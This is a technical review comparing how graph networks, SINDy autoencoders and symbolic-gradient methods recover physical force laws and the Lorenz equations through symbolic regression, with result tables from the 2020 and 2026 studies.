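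Vafa and colleagues had already made a strong reply in their original paper. A probe may find several descriptions of the world in the same network, but it doesn't show which one the network relies on. Their test measures what the network does with a new task. A force that disappears as soon as training resumes is of limited use to a scientist who wants a model that applies Newton's law to unfamiliar problems. Liu and colleagues can answer that the 2025 failure came from particular choices about bins and context, and doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn forces.

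The formulas on both sides share a weakness because Vafa and colleagues used true forces to fine-tune the transformer, and Internò and colleagues used them to fit the probe. By contrast, Cranmer and colleagues never gave their graph networks the forces between pairs, so the networks found any force law in their messages by themselves.

Researchers could run a comparable test with a short-context transformer. The straight-line part of the prediction would bypass the network, and the rest would pass through a hidden layer with two components, followed only by a linear output. For the predictions to be accurate in two dimensions, the two components would have to be a linear transformation of the part that isn't straight-line motion, which is nearly proportional to the acceleration when time steps are short. PySR could then search for the components' formulas without force labels.

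## Do penalties recover the law as reliably as a fixed message size?

That test would fix the hidden layer at two components. The alternative is a wide layer with a penalty, but in the two studies that compared these methods on the same data, only the bottleneck recovered every force. The 2020 paper's conclusion does not make this distinction, stating that networks with either a bottleneck or an L1 penalty can learn linear transformations of the force. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, also says that symbolic regression can turn messages into a readable law when a sparsity constraint limits their dimension.

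| | Cranmer and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2026 |
| Forces | charge, 1/r, 1/r², spring | the same four |
| Dimensions | two and three | two |
| Bodies | four or eight | four |
| Data for each system | 10,000 simulations of 1,000 steps | one million samples, 70% for training |
| Edge and node functions | two hidden layers of 300 units each | three hidden layers of 300 units each |
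| Networks | unconstrained, bottleneck, L1, KL | the same four, plus pruning |
| Formula search | PySR with the same settings for every force | PySR, 7,000 iterations, complexity up to 25 |
| Components searched | the most important one | the two most important |

Each study has eight tests per network, but they are different tests. In 2020 they are four forces in two and three dimensions, and in 2026 they are two message components for each of four forces. (Cranmer and colleagues also simulated springs with friction and a force that switches off at short distances, but left both out of this comparison.)

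### The 2020 results

In the table below, R² measures how well a weighted sum of the true force components matches the leading message components. A tick means the search recovered the force law.

| Force | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
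| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |
| Laws recovered | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

On these figures, L1 beats the bottleneck only for the three-dimensional spring, ties with it on three systems and is behind on the other four. The paper's main text, however, says that the L1 network showed the highest correlations with the true forces. Where L1 is behind, the gap is small for 1/r² and very large for charges. Without charges, both methods average an R² above 0.99.

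The KL results are harder to interpret because a higher R² does not go with more success in recovering the law. The spring and the 1/r² force in three dimensions both have an R² of 0.214, but the search recovered only the spring law. It also failed on the two-dimensional 1/r² force, with an R² of 0.770, but succeeded on the three-dimensional 1/r force, with an R² of 0.332.

Cranmer and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch. One possible reason is that the search used a single component, while R² may be an average over two or three. If one of three components matched the force perfectly and the other two were unrelated to it, the average would be 0.333. Another possible reason is that R² depends mostly on the largest forces, whereas the search minimized the absolute error. A few badly encoded close encounters could therefore lower R² a lot without preventing the search from finding the law.

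The same paper also gives the three-dimensional spring under KL as an example of failure, with the formula 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which has no rest length. Eureqa produced that formula, but the researchers switched to PySR for the table so that they could hold the search settings fixed. They report that the two programs gave equivalent results for simple equations, given enough time. Eureqa may have stopped too early here, or the researchers may have judged the PySR formula more generously, but the paper prints only the Eureqa formula.

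The ticks also don't show how complete the formulas were. A conference reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues noticed that the bottleneck formula for the three-dimensional 1/r² force,

(0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³

has no Δz term. The reviewer asked for a table of successes and failures, and the published version has one, with a tick for this case. A linear transformation can produce a component with no z part, but a weight of exactly zero would be a coincidence. More likely, the selection rule preferred a shorter formula to one with a small extra term.

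### The 2026 replication

Tan and colleagues searched two components per network and added footnotes about missing directions. The table gives the number of components with the right form, with the test error in brackets. The last row is a stricter count derived from the footnotes, which includes a force only if both formulas have the right form and together cover both directions.

| Force | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Pruning | L1 | KL |
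|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 (18.20) | 2 (19.12) | 2 (19.40) | 1 (18.06) | 0 (39.80) |
| 1/r | 1 (0.26) | 2 (0.25) | 2 (0.28) | 2 (0.32) | 0 (15.40) |
| 1/r² | 1 (24.07) | 2 (25.25) | 2 (23.77) | 1 (21.67) | 2 (57.80) |
| Spring | 2 (0.24) | 2 (0.16) | 2 (0.23) | 2 (0.20) | 2 (7.29) |
| Components, out of 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Whole forces, out of 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the unconstrained network's large apparent improvement over 2020 disappears once the footnotes are taken into account. For springs, both of its formulas contain only Δy, so they describe the same half of the force. The other half may have been in one of the 98 components that nobody searched.

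A formula that contains only one direction isn't always a problem. In the KL network's formulas for springs, one component contains Δx and the other contains Δy, so together they give the whole force. The bottleneck network's formulas for charges do the same.

Pruning matched the bottleneck apart from two small flaws. One charge formula covers only one direction, and one 1/r formula has a small constant added to a term. The researchers chose the final width of two themselves, so this result is further evidence for a fixed width rather than for penalties.

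Some of the successes are generous. One of the formulas that Tan and colleagues list as successful comes from the L1 network on the 1/r² force:

m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³

The 0.435 does not belong there. If Δx and Δy are both −0.2, the bracket should be −0.4 but comes out at +0.035, so this message component has the wrong sign for a very close neighbour, where the force is strongest. (The footnote on this entry says that a direction is missing, but the printed formula has both.)

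The totals are the same in both studies, six for L1 and four for KL, but the individual results did not all replicate. In two dimensions, the KL network recovered the 1/r law and failed on 1/r² in 2020, whereas in 2026 it failed on both components for 1/r and recovered both for 1/r². The L1 network recovered the 1/r² law in 2020 but only one of its two components in 2026.

### Why does L1 fail on charges?

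L1 performed poorly on charges in both studies. In 2020 its R² was lower than the unconstrained network's, and in 2026 it produced one correct component out of two, covering a single direction. The bottleneck recovered the law in both studies. Neither paper explains the difference.

Poor training can't fully explain L1's failure on charges. Every network had an error of about 50 or more on two-dimensional charges in 2020, but in three dimensions the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, 0.94, and its R² was still only 0.002. The steepness of the force can't fully explain the failure either, because the 1/r² gravitational force depends on distance in the same way and L1 recovered it.

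Charges differ from gravity in that the force can change sign. In the 2020 simulations every charge is +1 or −1, and the force is proportional to the product q₁q₂, where q₁ belongs to the receiver. One conjecture is that the L1 network leaves q₁ out of the message. The node function also receives the receiver's charge, so it could do the multiplication after the sum, much as it can divide by the receiver's mass. The message would then be a mixture of

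q₂Δx/r³ and q₂Δy/r³

For a positive receiver this is a mixture of the force components, and for a negative receiver it is the same mixture with the opposite sign. In a single fit over both kinds of receiver, the two halves cancel and R² is close to zero, even though the message would be an exact linear transformation of the force for each receiver separately.

This conjecture would account for values like 0.002 and 0.004, but not for why the bottleneck model's messages contained the full product q₁q₂, since that model has the same freedom. If the conjecture were right, the search should also have returned a recognizable formula containing q₂ alone, but the paper doesn't print what it returned. Researchers could check the conjecture without new training by computing R² separately for positive and negative receivers, and both values should be close to 1 if it is right.

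### Prediction error as a guide

The three-dimensional charge result also shows that choosing a network by its prediction error can be risky. Here are the test errors from 2020 for the same eight systems.

| Force | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Charge, 3D | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
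| 1/r², 2D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/r², 3D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |

On two-dimensional springs, the unconstrained network and the bottleneck have errors of 0.047 and 0.046, but their R² values are 0.032 and 1.000. Similarly, in the 2026 results for charges, the unconstrained network predicted slightly better than the bottleneck but had no correct component, while the bottleneck had two. A researcher studying an unknown force could not calculate R², which requires the true force, and could not detect the problem from the test error.

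A large error doesn't rule out a correct formula either. The KL network's error on the three-dimensional 1/r force was 70 times the bottleneck's, but the search still recovered the law. The loss of accuracy is still a serious drawback. In 2026, the KL network's error on the 1/r force was 15.4, while the accelerations had a standard deviation of about 9.4. If the published error is an average over the two directions, the network did worse than always predicting the average acceleration would have, and if it is a sum over both, the network did at best 18% better.

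The bottleneck has no comparable drawback. One of the 2020 reviewers asked whether it predicted worse than the other networks simply because it was smaller. In two dimensions, it has about a quarter fewer weights than the unconstrained network, but across all 12 simulations its error was lower than that network's in six and higher in only four. L1 often predicted better than both, so a researcher who only wants predictions has a reason to prefer it.

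### Would the results hold up in another run?

Neither study reports training the same network several times from different random starting points. SymTorch's tutorial for the 2026 experiment uses one fixed seed to split the data and choose the examples for the search. The opposite KL results for 1/r and 1/r² could come from chance differences between runs, or from the extra hidden layer and other changes in the setup.

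The counts alone are also weak evidence that the bottleneck is more reliable, because the 2020 comparison gave it and L1 only eight tests each. A method that works 70% of the time would pass all eight about 6% of the time. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 16 tests, both would have landed on L1 23% of the time. The R² values make the case much stronger, since a gap between 0.002 and 0.980 is unlikely to be a small accident of training, and L1 had trouble with the same force again six years later.

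Both studies also tried only one weight for each penalty, so they show only that the penalties were less reliable than a fixed message size at those weights. A different L1 weight might work on charges, and a weaker KL penalty might give more complete force laws.

A bottleneck can also fail to give the right formula if training or search is too short. The SymTorch tutorial trains a two-component network on springs for 30 epochs, instead of the 100 in the paper, and runs the search for 200 iterations instead of 7,000. For the second message component, the list of candidates includes

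−1.463(Δy − 0.689Δx)(1/r − 0.996)

which is the spring law with a rest length of 1.004. But PySR selected

(Δy − 0.686Δx)(1/(r + 0.115) − 0.062m₁ + 0.661) log r

even though a spring force contains neither a logarithm nor a mass. The wrong formula had an error of 0.028, against 0.066 for the right one. The lowest error on the list was 0.020, so PySR's default cutoff of 1.5 times that figure excluded the spring law before any comparison of scores. More searching would probably not have helped, because the network's messages still differed from the true force after the short training.

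### An independent test of the narrow network

Miles Cranmer is an author of both comparisons, and the 2026 one used data from the 2020 simulation code. A separate group, Han, Kammer and Fink, tested the 2020 network with messages of the same dimension as the force in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions* (2022). They used eight particles with spring, charge, 1/r and discontinuous forces, and reported averages over five experiments.

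The network predicted accelerations well, but its messages were poor estimates of the forces. For springs, the error in the messages was 100 to 1,000 times as large as in the researchers' own design, which replaces the learned node function with a fixed calculation that adds up the messages and divides by the mass. The messages also violated Newton's third law, since swapping two particles did not simply reverse the message's sign.

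Han and colleagues used a stricter test than the 2020 study, so their result does not necessarily contradict it. They compared the raw messages with the forces without first undoing any linear transformation, so a message of 0.30Fₓ + 0.68F_y would count as a large error. They argue that a linear correlation with the force is necessary but not sufficient for a message to be the force. The messages' failure to obey Newton's third law is more informative, because a fixed mixture of force components would still reverse when two particles swap places. Adding a constant offset or dividing each message by the receiver's mass would break that symmetry without preventing the network from predicting the accelerations correctly.

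## What does a match up to a linear transformation leave undetermined?

Han and colleagues counted any mixing of the force components as an error, while the 2020 and 2026 comparisons allowed for it. Which test is fairer depends on how the mixing affects the formula. The formula stays short if the network mixes only the outputs of the part being distilled, but mixing the inputs as well can make even a very simple law unrecognizable.

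### Mixed outputs

A two-component message has the form e = Af + c, where f is the force. The predictions don't determine the four numbers in the matrix A or, when the number of neighbours is fixed, the two in c. But each message component is a weighted sum of force components plus a constant, which a symbolic search can find almost as easily as the force itself.

A reader can often undo the mixing afterwards. If the force acts along the line between the bodies, the two extracted formulas look like this:

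e₁ = (aΔx + bΔy)s(r)  and  e₂ = (cΔx + dΔy)s(r)

Solving them for s(r)Δx and s(r)Δy gives the force except for its overall strength, because doubling s and halving the four weights leaves the messages unchanged. The node function determines the strength because it must turn the messages into accelerations of the right size. A formula for the whole network therefore has no mixing left. Solving for the force requires both components. The 2020 searches used only one, which shows how the force depends on distance but does not show its direction.

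### The receiver's mass

The matrix A may also depend on the receiving body. In the 1/r² simulation, the force on body 1 from body 2 has size m₁m₂/r², but the extracted formulas contain m₂ and not m₁. Tan and colleagues found the same omission for the 1/r force and list it as a limitation. They explain that the edge function can compute either forces, which the node function adds up and divides by m₁, or accelerations, m₂/r², which the node function only has to pass on. Both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data on accelerations could favour one of them.

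The formulas printed for springs and charges also lack m₁, but in those systems the force doesn't depend on mass, so the messages are forces, whereas for gravity they are accelerations. In each case the message leaves out the receiver's mass, probably because that function is easier to learn. For gravity, m₁ then cancels out of the whole calculation. For a spring, the node function divides by m₁ once for each body, so the edge function doesn't have to do it for every pair.

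This affects how to read the R² values from 2020. Cranmer and colleagues drew the logarithm of each mass from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If m₁ is independent of everything else, a message without m₁ can match a force that contains it with an R² of at most e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Yet the bottleneck network scored 1.000 on the two-dimensional 1/r force, and its formula has no m₁. So the "true force" in the comparison was almost certainly the force per unit of the receiver's mass.

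For prediction, the missing mass makes no difference, but as a statement about forces the formula is wrong. With masses of 1 and 10 at a distance of 1, the messages have sizes 10 and 1, whereas the real forces are both 10. Newton's third law is enough to repair this. Suppose the real force is the message multiplied by some function s of the receiver's mass. The forces on the two bodies must be equal in size, so

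s(m₁)m₂ = s(m₂)m₁

for all masses, which is possible only if s(m) is proportional to m. The product m₁m₂ then returns. Lemos and colleagues built the third law into their network from the start, and their formula has both masses.

### Mixed inputs

In the particle experiments, the edge function received positions and masses in their ordinary coordinates, so the network could mix only what came out. A network that has to find its own variables can mix both sides. The standard example is the Lorenz system:

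dz₁/dt = σ(z₂ − z₁)
dz₂/dt = z₁(ρ − z₃) − z₂
dz₃/dt = z₁z₂ − βz₃

Multiplied out, this has seven terms. Write it as dz/dt = g(z), and suppose the network learns h = Az instead of z. The law for the learned variables is then

dh/dt = A g(A⁻¹h)

The A on the left mixes the outputs. By itself it would give the three equations at most 15 terms between them, because g contains only five different terms (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₁z₂ and z₁z₃). The A⁻¹ inside g can add more. It replaces z₁ and z₃ with weighted sums of h₁, h₂ and h₃, so the product z₁z₃ expands into as many as six terms. If the network also adds constants to its variables, each equation can have all ten coefficients of a general quadratic (one constant, three linear terms and six products), for a total of 30 terms instead of seven.

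A linear change of coordinates can make an equation's expression tree much larger. The three Lorenz equations need five, seven and seven nodes in their original coordinates, while a transformed equation with ten terms needs 49 when written out in full. Factoring reduces this to 31, because z₁ appears in both products, but a 31-node equation is still much harder for a search to find than a seven-node one.

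Tan and colleagues ran into this problem. They simulated one long Lorenz trajectory and turned its three variables into ten observed ones with a random linear map. Their network had a linear encoder from ten numbers to three, a small network that predicted how the three would change, and a linear decoder back to ten. They then ran PySR on the small network, allowing only addition, subtraction and multiplication and at most 35 nodes per equation. The second of the three formulas was

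dh₂/dt = h₁(−0.34h₂ − 4.46) − (h₂ + 0.53)(0.01h₃² − 16.31) + 8.72h₃

The formulas traced out the two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system once the researchers converted the result back to the original variables. They attribute the unfamiliar equations partly to the arbitrary coordinates and partly to the network's own errors. The coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because a linear change of variables turns a quadratic law into another quadratic law, while the formula above contains the cubic term h₂h₃² and the third formula also has cubic terms.

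A second check works in any linear coordinates. The divergence is the sum of the three rates at which each dh/dt changes with its own variable. It measures how fast a small cloud of starting points shrinks in volume, and a linear transformation leaves it unchanged. For the Lorenz system it is −(σ + 1 + β) everywhere, or −13.7 with the constants in this experiment. For the extracted formulas it is about −10.8 where all three variables are zero, and it changes by about 2 for each unit of h₂. So the formulas only approximate the Lorenz system, even after allowing for the transformation.

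The formulas were still a useful approximation. On the second half of the original trajectory, which the researchers had held back for testing, the network left 0.09% of the variance unexplained and the formulas left 0.18%. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, the formulas had a much lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its single trajectory. Random starting points also tend to lie away from the region that a long trajectory settles into, where a low-degree polynomial may be a better guess than the network's straight-line pieces.

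### Does an L1 penalty fix the axes?

The squared penalty in the Lorenz experiment can't select a set of axes, because rotating a vector doesn't change the sum of its squares. An L1 penalty looks more promising, because the penalty on a force of size 1 is 1 if the force points along an axis and 1.41 if it points halfway between two.

But training averages the penalty over many forces. If they point in all directions equally often, each component of a unit force averages 2/π in absolute value, so the total is 4/π (about 1.27) however the network rotates its axes. In three dimensions the total is always 1.5. Rotation also doesn't change the average of any other penalty that depends only on the message. Cranmer and colleagues drew every coordinate of the starting positions from the same normal distribution, so their forces had no preferred direction. As expected, the L1 network mixed Δx and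 Δy in its spring formula.

L1 can still rule out some kinds of mixing. If the readout weights are limited, as they must be for the penalty to work, the penalty is lowest when the message components measure the force along perpendicular directions. Slanted directions would need larger readout weights to separate them. This leaves a rotation and the overall scale undetermined.

Some of the 2026 networks separated Δx from Δy, including the bottleneck for charges, which had no penalty on its messages. The prediction error may be responsible, because it sums absolute errors in x and y separately, so it depends on the choice of axes. Or the search may have dropped a small second term.

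### When sparsity identifies single variables

Rotations do affect the sparsity penalty if the true variables are usually zero. Suppose every force lay along either the x axis or the y axis. The average penalty would be 1 for messages along the same axes and 1.41 for messages rotated by 45 degrees.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out conditions under which a network must recover individual variables. They study classifiers rather than physical laws. Hidden variables z determine the probability of each label through a weight vector w for each class, and the network predicts the label from its internal values h(z) with its own weight vectors u. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, then for any two classes a and b

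(uₐ − u_b) · h(z) = (wₐ − w_b) · z

because both sides equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With enough internal dimensions, the part of h that affects the predictions must therefore be a linear function of z. The argument plays the same role here as the one about sums does for messages, and it leaves the same mixing undetermined. With too few dimensions, the best encoder is generally not linear at all.

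One way to remove the mixing requires that the hidden variables and internal values are never negative, that the two are equal in number, and that training keeps the internal values small for a given variance. To see how these conditions work together, let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1.

| Internal value | Variance | Average square | Ever negative? |
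|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2 | no |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Adding the two variables incurs a larger penalty than keeping them separate. Subtracting them would incur a smaller one, but negative values are not allowed. In the tests, every network recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. Networks recovered them individually only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the outputs were also non-negative, and they did so slowly. When the variables lay on a sphere, which has no preferred direction, they stayed mixed.

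The other way works after training. Suppose the labels depend only on a few weighted sums of many variables, and at most k of the variables are non-zero at a time. If no non-zero combination of 2k or fewer variables cancels out in those sums, two different sparse states can't produce the same sums, so a search for the sparsest state that fits them finds the right one. This method recovered the variables almost perfectly when their true values were available to fit the decoder. Without those values, the correlation between the recovered and true variables was about 0.86 when only one was active at a time, and it fell as more became active.

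Neither result applies to the force experiments, because force components are negative as often as positive and are rarely zero. Zhou and Klindt found that allowing negative hidden variables substantially weakened the recovery of individual variables.

### Penalizing the terms of the equation

The Lorenz variables aren't sparse either, but their equations have few terms. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) uses sparsity in the equations to choose the coordinates. The method combines an autoencoder, whose few hidden variables serve as the coordinates, with SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). SINDy writes each coordinate's rate of change as a weighted sum of terms from a fixed library and is designed to make most of the weights zero.

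The two parts train together. The loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction, errors in the predicted rates of change, and the absolute size of the weights in the equations (an L1 penalty). Every 500 passes through the data, the program permanently deletes any term whose weight is below 0.1. The L1 penalty and the deletions favor coordinates in which the equations have few terms. The program then trains for a final 1,000 passes without the L1 penalty, which would leave the surviving weights slightly too small.

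Their Lorenz test was harder than the one in 2026. The 128 observed numbers mixed the three variables with their cubes, so the decoder had to be nonlinear. A linear encoder could still have recovered the variables, but theirs was nonlinear too, and a nonlinear encoder can bend the coordinates as well as mix them. The library had 20 terms for each equation. The best of the shortest models was

dh₁/dt = −10.0h₁ − 10.9h₂
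dh₂/dt = −0.9h₂ + 9.6h₁h₃
dh₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7h₃ − 3.1h₁h₂

This has seven terms, as the usual Lorenz equations do, but the second equation lacks its h₁ term and the third has an extra constant. Champion and colleagues showed that shifting h₃ and rescaling two of the variables restores the usual form, with constants of 10.0, 27.7 and 2.7 instead of the true 10, 28 and 2.67. The shift was necessary because measuring z₃ from ρ instead of from zero removes one term from the Lorenz system and adds another, so a penalty on the number of terms is the same for both forms. No mixing of variables remained. The divergence of the printed model is −13.6 everywhere, against a true value of −13.67.

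| | Tan and colleagues | Champion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observed data | 10 linear mixtures | 128 mixtures, including cubes |
| Encoder | linear | nonlinear |
| Search for the equations | after training | during training |
| Result | approximate, with cubic terms | Lorenz form after shifting and scaling |
| Divergence, with the true value in brackets | varies (−13.7) | −13.6 (−13.67) |

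The method didn't find this form reliably. Of ten runs on the same data with different starting weights, two produced models with seven terms, two with ten, one with 11 and five with 15 or more. The ten-term models had the lowest errors. One of them had about a third as much unexplained variance in the rates of change as the seven-term model. Champion and colleagues chose the shortest model, which was right for the Lorenz system, but a researcher who chose by lowest error would have picked a ten-term one.

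For a video of a swinging pendulum, five of ten runs found the correct equation, d²z/dt² = −sin z. Here the library fixes even the scale of z. If the network learned h = 2z instead, the law would be d²h/dt² = −2 sin(h/2), which a library with sin h but not sin(h/2) can't express exactly.

The method also needs the number of hidden variables in advance. Because it works with rates of change, it needs nearly noise-free data too. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) adds a module that estimates the measurement error during training. On noisy Lorenz data, the modified method recovered interpretable equations and a good estimate of the noise.

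### Searching without fixing the coordinates

All of these methods change how the network trains so that its variables suit the search. The alternative is to leave training alone and design a search that works regardless of how the network has transformed the variables. This would work on networks that are already trained, and it would avoid penalties that can make predictions worse.

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, does this for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g has a short formula and φ is some invertible distortion that training happened to produce. By the chain rule,

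∇f = φ′(g) ∇g

The gradient ∇f is the list of rates at which f changes with each input. At every point, the distortion φ only multiplies the gradient of g by a number, so the gradients of f and g are parallel. If g = x₁² + 2x₂², for example, the gradient points along (x₁, 2x₂) whether the neuron contains g, its cube or its exponential. The method scales the network's gradients to length 1 and uses a genetic search to look for a formula whose scaled gradients match them, without requiring the formula to reproduce the neuron's output.

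Wetzel also proves the converse, that f must be a function of g if the gradients are parallel everywhere. The proof assumes that the ratio of the two gradient lengths depends only on g, which isn't always true. If g has two separate peaks, f could rise faster than g on one of them but not on the other, and the gradients would still be parallel.

The tests used classifiers trained on 10,000 points, labelled according to whether a formula was above or below a threshold.

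| True rule | Extracted formula |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², after squaring |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling |
| x₁ exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) > 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

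Wetzel counts four of the six forms as exact and two, the second and the last, as approximations. For the second, the search returned a linear function whose square resembles the true rule. The true rule, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), is negative for some inputs, but a square never is, so the match holds only in part of the plane.

In the last case, the subtraction and the division define the same boundary, because the denominator is positive and the quotient is therefore above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. Wetzel explains the subtraction as an approximation of the division, but for classification the two are equivalent. The network was trained only on labels, which didn't require it to compute the quotient.

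A symbolic search run directly on the labels, without a network, found three of the six rules. In a seventh test, the direct search and the gradient method both succeeded but found different formulas. The products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were either both above 1 or both below it, so either product was enough to classify a point. The direct search returned x₁x₂, while the gradient method found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the expression the network had used.

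In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) applied the method to conserved quantities, where this kind of distortion is unavoidable. If energy stays constant, so does its cube, and a network trained to recognize states from the same trajectory can use either. From a network with one hidden neuron, they recovered v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ for a particle whose energy is half of v² + x² + 0.5x⁴. They report correct formulas in all 12 tests, which also included angular momentum and the determinant of a matrix. But they took two steps that would be impossible with an unknown law. They picked the formula closest to the known answer from each list of candidates, and in some cases they widened the range of the data after the network had learned only a polynomial approximation.

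Ignoring φ is a problem when the researcher wants to know φ. For example, if the energy of a pair depends only on the distance r, the search can't distinguish 1/r from 1/r², because their gradients point the same way everywhere. Wetzel's remedy is to run an ordinary symbolic regression after the search has found g, fitting the output as a function of that one variable. This also recovers any threshold.

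The method also affects training somewhat. Wetzel recommends a smooth activation function called ELU because the more common ReLU gives unreliable gradients. The graph networks of 2020 and 2026 used ReLU. He also notes that the method can't capture information spread over several neurons and works better in bottleneck layers. If a message component mixed Fₓ and F_y, the method would return the mixture.

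For mixed variables like those in the Lorenz experiment, the search would have to allow for an unknown matrix instead of an unknown φ. A researcher who suspected a quadratic law could fit all 30 coefficients by ordinary regression, with no symbolic search, and then look for the change of coordinates that leaves the fewest terms. The quadratic parts of the three equations share the factor z₁ in any linear coordinates, so finding that factor would be a starting point.

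## When is the extracted formula only approximate?

Choosing the right coordinates helps only if the network contains a short formula in some coordinates. It may not contain one because it learned the law imperfectly or because the law has no short form. In large networks, the calculation may also be spread over so many parts that none of them has its own formula.

### How much noise hides a formula?

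Suppose a quantity follows a formula exactly, but every measurement of it has a random error. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) asked how large the errors can get before no method can identify the formula from the data alone.

They compared formulas by description length, the amount of information it takes to state a formula and then the deviations of the data from it. Compared with a plain constant, the true formula shortens the description of N measurements by

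(N/2) ln(1 + V/s²) nats

where V is the variance of the true function and s is the standard deviation of the noise. But the true formula takes longer to state, by Δ + ½(k − 1) ln N nats, where k is its number of constants and Δ depends on its operations. When this cost exceeds the saving, the constant describes the data better, and the data no longer single out the true formula.

For a formula with three constants and a Δ of 20 nats, the noise limit is about 1.25 times the function's standard deviation with 100 measurements, and over nine times with 5,000. These are upper limits, because another formula may score better than the true one at a lower noise level. In one test with 100 measurements, other formulas began to score better on some of the 40 datasets at a noise level of about 0.6, and did so on nearly all of them above 2.

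The change is abrupt, whereas fits that add up standard functions such as waves get worse gradually. *Limits of spectral learning under noise* (2026) draws this contrast and suggests that the gaps between one formula and the next may explain it. It may still be possible to tell which variables matter when the formula can't be recovered, but *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) calls this an open question.

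The same calculation applies to a formula that is almost right. Suppose leaving out one small term changes the function by only 0.01% of its variance, while including it makes the formula 10 nats longer and adds one constant. With 5,000 measurements, the shorter formula scores better once the noise exceeds about 13% of the function's standard deviation. Small terms therefore drop out at much lower noise levels than the main ones.

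Real search programs may fail well before these limits. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that PySR's recovery rate fell to nearly 0% when the researchers added noise of up to a tenth of the signal. In *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026), PySR recovered 31 of 132 targets with 0.1% noise, but that test counts a formula as recovered if its numerical error is small enough, whatever its form. With noisy data, it is also unclear what counts as recovery. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) points out that noise always shifts the best value of A in a formula like cos(Ax), so the researchers refit candidates to noiseless data before judging them.

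### A network's errors are not random

A trained network makes the same error every time it receives the same input, so taking more samples reveals its errors in greater detail instead of averaging them out like random noise. Suppose a longer, wrong formula takes 20 more nats to state than the true law but accounts for 5% of the variance in the network's errors. It shortens the description of the data by about 0.026 nats per sample, so after about 780 samples, the wrong formula and the data together take fewer nats to describe than they would with the true law. Distillation typically uses 5,000 samples. This may be why, in the SymTorch tutorial, a formula with a logarithm fitted the briefly trained network better than the spring law did.

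Noise-free training data don't prevent these errors. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained small neural networks on their data. As the noise approached zero, the error of the selected formulas kept falling, but the networks' error levelled off because the networks still had to interpolate between data points.

The graph networks of 2020 and 2026 also have difficulty with forces that grow steeply at short distances. They use ReLU units, so their outputs consist of straight pieces, while 1/r² curves more sharply as r approaches zero. A straight piece that starts and ends on the curve can be only about 0.12r² wide if the error is to stay within 1% of the force at r = 1. Covering distances from 0.01 to 1 takes about 860 such pieces, roughly 780 of them below r = 0.1, where the training data contain few examples.

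The errors that Tan and colleagues report fit this explanation. As a share of the standard deviation of the accelerations, the bottleneck network's average error was about 8% for charges and the 1/r² force, but only 2% to 3% for springs and the 1/r force.

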